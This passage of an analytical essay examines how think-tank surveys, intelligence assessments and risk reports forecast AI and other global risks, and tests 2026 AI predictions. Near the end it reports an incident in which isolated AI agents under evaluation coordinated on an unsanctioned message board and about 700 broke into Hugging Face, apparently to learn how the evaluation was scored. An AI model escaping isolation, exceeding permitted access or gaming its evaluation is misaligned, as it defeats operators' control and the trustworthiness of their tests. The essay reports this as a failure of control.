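Clayton now also has a direct interest in what such a report would say about AI, because he took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the council did write a new public outlook on AI, its analysts would be working for the official who leads the policies they might question.

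### What current and former intelligence officials still publish on AI

US intelligence agencies still publish an Annual Threat Assessment, as the law requires. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) focuses on direct and serious threats during the next year. The top concerns it lists for American territory are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction. AI isn't on that list but has its own short section, next to one on quantum computing.

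The agencies treat AI mainly as a contest between states. They call China the most capable competitor and say it aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, drawing on its skilled workforce, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. Advanced chips matter because the largest models depend on them and few places can make them. The agencies note that armies have used AI in recent wars to help select targets and speed up decisions. They expect it to affect weapons design, cyber operations and the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles.

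The US intelligence assessment says little about loss of control. It says it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", but doesn't explain how people might lose control or how likely that is. It comes closest to an explanation when discussing military and intelligence uses, which it says need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before anyone deploys them widely. Defense One (2026) reasonably read this as a warning about autonomy in warfare. Among the Atlantic Council's respondents, 73 percent expect something close to what the assessment warns against. At the Senate hearing on the assessment, Gabbard gave a more immediate example of danger from AI, an extortion campaign whose perpetrators used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions.

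A one-year assessment suits threats like that extortion campaign better than slow changes such as the transfer of decisions to machines. The agencies say they include threats where early attention might prevent something worse. But without Global Trends, they no longer publish a regular report on the decades in which many of AI's larger effects might appear.

Some former council officials still publish forecasts outside government, but these also look mainly at the coming year. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, first published in *Foreign Policy*, is the ninth list in an annual series that draws on its authors' experience at the council. Following intelligence practice, the list gives each risk a probability and a separate confidence level, which reflects the quality of the information behind the estimate. It reports medium to high confidence in all ten probabilities, but adds that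 they could still be wrong.

AI has its own entry on the 2026 list, "The Great Disruptor", and also appears in the entries on the American economy, nuclear weapons and discontent among the young. The former officials expect AI to make many jobs obsolete, but suggest the real problem may be that it delivers much less than its developers promise. Technology companies are increasingly borrowing to build data centres, while many businesses trying out AI see no return, so the former officials fear a crash at least as bad as the one in 2000. Their last sentence on AI mentions the concern of its own founders that it will make humans extinct. They give a single probability for the whole entry, so readers can't tell how likely they think extinction is compared with job losses or a market crash.

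## How far can these reports guide thinking about AI risk?

The Stimson Center's former intelligence officials give a probability for each of their risks, but the Atlantic Council, the World Economic Forum and Eurasia Group mostly don't, which makes their statements about AI hard to check. Many critics also object, usually first, to the choice of respondents.

### Who answers

Felton complained that the Atlantic Council's respondents select themselves, since people who agree to fill in a survey about the future may differ from those who decline. A further worry about the AI answers is that the council picks people for their knowledge of world affairs. Of these respondents, 58 percent expect AGI by 2036. Surveys of specialists suggest that this forecast is not unreasonable, though none asked quite the same question.

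Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, so their figure for 2036 must lie between the two. The strategists' 58 percent can't be compared directly with these probabilities because it is a share of people. The strategists do sound bolder, but they answered two years later, and the council's definition only requires AI to match people, regardless of cost.

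A newer survey, the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. On average, the experts gave a 23 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario by the end of 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance to a slow one. The rapid scenario describes particular feats instead of general intelligence, and its deadline is six years earlier than the council's, so someone could think it unlikely by 2030 and still expect AGI by 2036.

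Specialists don't offer a reliable standard either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, spent months trying to persuade each other. At the end, the median specialist saw a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Both groups also badly underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance of doing so by 2025 and superforecasters 2.3 percent, and it did so in July 2025.

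Foreign-policy experts may have more to offer on how governments will react to AI, where knowing how to build a model wouldn't help much. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another US think tank, asked experts how particular events would affect who holds advanced AI. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 65 percent thought that a major open-source release, or an alliance of poorer countries to share computing power, would spread advanced AI more widely. Fifty-three percent thought a US-China conflict would concentrate it, and 43 percent expected the same of a binding international treaty. CFR suggests that the last group was thinking of Cold War treaties that limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

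### How much the wording matters

The questionnaire for that survey, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines "frontier AI capabilities" before asking about them. The Atlantic Council's nuclear questions show how much wording can matter. The share of respondents expecting terrorist groups to use a nuclear weapon jumped from 3 to 20 percent. Aylward and colleagues acknowledged that naming these groups as an option might account for some of the increase, but still found the result concerning.

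Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 is another possible cause, since the council ran that survey only weeks afterward. But the share was still 19 percent a year later, which a lasting change in the list of options explains better than a temporary scare.

A larger shift followed between the 2025 and 2026 editions, when the share of respondents who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years fell from 48 percent to 22 percent.

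| Expected to use a nuclear weapon within ten years | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26% | 15% |
| North Korea | 24% | 10% |
| Terrorist groups | 19% | 8% |
| Israel | 12% | 5% |
| United States | 5% | 8% |

The drop is far too large to be chance. A different mix of men and women can't explain it either, because 44 percent of the men in the earlier survey expected nuclear use, so even an all-male panel would have produced twice the new figure. Aylward and colleagues suggest that respondents now see particular actors as less likely to use nuclear weapons. Amy Woolf, a nuclear-weapons specialist whose comment they published, mentions reduced concern about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

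The dates support Woolf's suggestion. The earlier survey ran from 15 November to 2 December 2024, according to the Atlantic Council. In those weeks Russia loosened its stated conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new ballistic missile at Ukraine.

But events in Ukraine don't explain why expectations fell so much for terrorists and Israel. The figures for North Korea, terrorist groups and Israel each dropped by about 58 percent, which suggests a common cause. One possible cause is a change in the survey's layout. If the council first asked whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon and only then asked who, fewer people might have named anyone. The rise for the United States doesn't fit that explanation, and Aylward and colleagues mention no change to the question, so this is only a suspicion. Still, the fall isn't good evidence of a collapse in nuclear fear unless a layout change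 can be ruled out.

The same caution applies to the AI results. If the council added "loss of control of an AI system" to a list of threats, a fifth of respondents might tick it, but many of them might do so only because it was listed. A question repeated word for word can still show a trend, even if the percentages in any one year mean little. The question about AI's overall impact has been repeated in this way.

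Asking for probabilities would help too. In a mid-2024 survey of over 700 international-relations scholars, described in Good Authority's *Would Russia use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, 74 percent put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine within two years at 20 percent or less. On a yes-or-no question, nearly all of that group would have answered "no", whether they thought the chance was one in five or one in a thousand.

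### What a severity ranking hides

The World Economic Forum's seven-point scale loses information in another way. Respondents rate the likely impact of each risk, and some will score a risk lower because they doubt it will happen.

Suppose risk A has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people over the next decade. Half of the respondents give it a 7 because it would be so terrible, and the other half give it a 1 because they think it won't happen. Risk B has a 90 percent chance of killing 200,000 people, and everyone gives it a 4. Both risks average 4 and share a rank, even though the expected death toll is 1 million for A and 180,000 for B, and A's worst case is 500 times as bad. A government might also prepare for them differently, since it could budget for B but would have to prevent A.

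This problem is especially likely with AI because people disagree so much about its worst outcomes. Publishing the spread of scores alongside the average would show some of that disagreement. In the example, A's scores would form two clusters and B's would form one.

The World Economic Forum's defenders could reply that probabilities for rare disasters are mostly guesswork. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) supports them up to a point. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, which may not be a good guide to the present, so forecasters have little to calibrate against, and they have no past case of an AI catastrophe.

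Even so, Carnegie Endowment sees value in the attempt, because it can help analysts find out why they disagree and compare ways of reducing a risk. Open Nuclear Network (2024) has shown that such an attempt is practical. Its survey, which it describes as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk, collected probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe, broke the risk down by adversaries and pathways, and asked about policies. A similar survey on AI could separate an accident from deliberate misuse. Its estimates might be poor, but people could debate and revise them, which is difficult to do with a ranking such as "fifth out of 33".

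The World Economic Forum's list of risks adds to the difficulty because it has only one item for AI itself. If AI rises next year, readers won't know whether respondents have become more afraid of unemployment or of losing control of AI. The Forum could add a separate item for loss of control. That would be simpler than folding the misinformation item into the AI one, which would create new problems because much misinformation has nothing to do with AI. A fixed list makes editions comparable, but the Forum has already been willing to add "online harms".

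### Recent news and missing scores

The Global Risks Report's best-known miss was the Covid-19 pandemic. In the January 2020 edition, respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. A year later, during the pandemic, respondents ranked them first by impact. The Atlantic Council's respondents reacted similarly as the pandemic receded. The share who expected public health to see the greatest growth in international cooperation fell from 25 percent at the end of 2022 to about 14 percent a year later.

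Two surveys a year apart, each looking ten years ahead, cover nine of the same years, so their results should differ greatly only if people learned something important in between. The share of respondents expecting China to try to take Taiwan by force went from 70 percent to 50, then to 65 and back to 70. It's hard to believe that the outlook for a whole decade changed that much and then changed back.

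Headlines don't explain every change in the survey's answers, however. After Donald Trump raised tariffs around the world, the share of respondents who named protectionism as the top threat to prosperity fell from 14 to 5 percent.

Specialists sometimes reject the survey's results. In the latest edition, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on international economics at the Atlantic Council, called these respondents "very likely wrong". They noted that the American economy was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and calculated that China would overtake it in 2041 if both kept growing at their 2025 rates. They also noted that Bloomberg's economists had moved their forecast of when this would happen from the early 2030s to the mid-2040s.

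Lipsky and Yin measure the economies at market exchange rates, whereas respondents may have been thinking of industrial output or control of supply chains. Even so, they may be right that the panel repeated conventional wisdom from before the pandemic. A year earlier, Lipsky had similarly criticized optimism about the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and blamed media coverage for it. The council deserves credit for printing both objections beside the results. But on the economy, as on AGI, its own specialists doubted the panel's majority view.

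Nobody has yet scored the panel's forecasts, since even the first survey's ten-year period doesn't end until the end of 2032. A few answers can already be checked. In late 2024, just over a third of respondents expected Israel to fight a direct war with Iran by 2035, and the war began the following June. One event is little evidence of the panel's general accuracy, and because respondents didn't give probabilities, we can't tell how wrong the majority were.

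Eurasia Group's forecasts each cover one calendar year, so it could build a track record much faster. Bremmer has publicly reviewed some of his past lists. But his essays contain few probabilities or agreed tests of whether a forecast came true, so he largely decides for himself which ones count as correct.

### AI predictions against the events of 2026

Some evidence is already available to test several statements about AI from early 2026. The clearest failure is Graham Brookie's view that AI can't produce new information or expand the knowledge it trains on. Brookie runs the Atlantic Council's technology programmes.

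In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof passed a computer check. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation whose core a Claude model found without human input. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the analyst djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

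Defending Brookie on the grounds that a proof only draws out what the axioms already contain would imply that human mathematicians have never produced new information either. A narrower version of the claim holds, because a model can't reliably state the result of yesterday's election unless someone or something reports it.

The "ceiling" that Emerson Brooking expected soon hasn't appeared. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index combining many benchmarks, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found more direct evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

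METR thinks most of that acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. This weakens Brooking's argument as well as his timing, because he reasoned that progress depends on exponential growth in computing power and energy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Brooking gave no date for a ceiling, and one could still come later.

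The evidence better supports his colleague Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who said she wouldn't trust AI to forecast world affairs. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a test that scores models and people on the same questions about future events. Superforecasters had an average error score of 0.081 (lower is better), against 0.101 for the best model. But the institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Her judgement of the systems then available was sound, but the more general argument that human affairs are too irregular for machines to forecast may not hold for long.

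The World Economic Forum's two-year rank for AI, 30th of 33, is harder to assess. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

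This was a failure of control because many systems together did something their operator hadn't allowed. It makes a low rank look complacent but doesn't prove it wrong. Respondents were comparing AI's harm with the harm from wars, recessions and extreme weather across the world, and one break-in is small on that scale. The two-year period they were considering also doesn't end until late summer 2027. The incident fits Eurasia Group's warning that models would increasingly resist human control, but that warning was for 2025, so under strict scoring the incident wouldn't make it a correct prediction.

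It is also too early to tell whether the 58 percent who expect AGI by 2036 are right. The mathematical results make their forecast easier to believe, but the council's definition of AGI covers "any task", and proving theorems is only one kind of mental work.

### What the authors can say in their defence

The Atlantic Council's main defence is that the survey is meant to provoke thought, so accuracy is the wrong test. John Herbst, a former US ambassador who commented on the 2025 edition, wrote that survey respondents "are not seers". The council weakens this defence by also calling the series an authoritative forecast and its respondents "forecasters". But the defence still has merit, because a useful warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts.

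Markus Garlauskas, who directs the council's work on Indo-Pacific security, took this view of the 2025 results. Aylward and colleagues quote him calling the growing fear of an attack on Taiwan a hopeful sign, since it might push Taiwan and the United States to prepare and so deter an attack. The respondents' prediction would then be wrong, but the survey would have done some good.

Perceptions also matter whether or not they are correct. Governments that expect AGI within ten years may restrict chip exports, pay for data centres or seek a treaty, and their rivals will respond to those decisions. A survey of people close to government can provide early signs of such moves, so the 58 percent can be read as evidence of how a foreign-policy community may act.

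This defence works best for dangers the council asks about. Garlauskas could call for better preparation because the survey asked respondents about Taiwan. The council has published no answers about loss of control over AI that could prompt a similar call.
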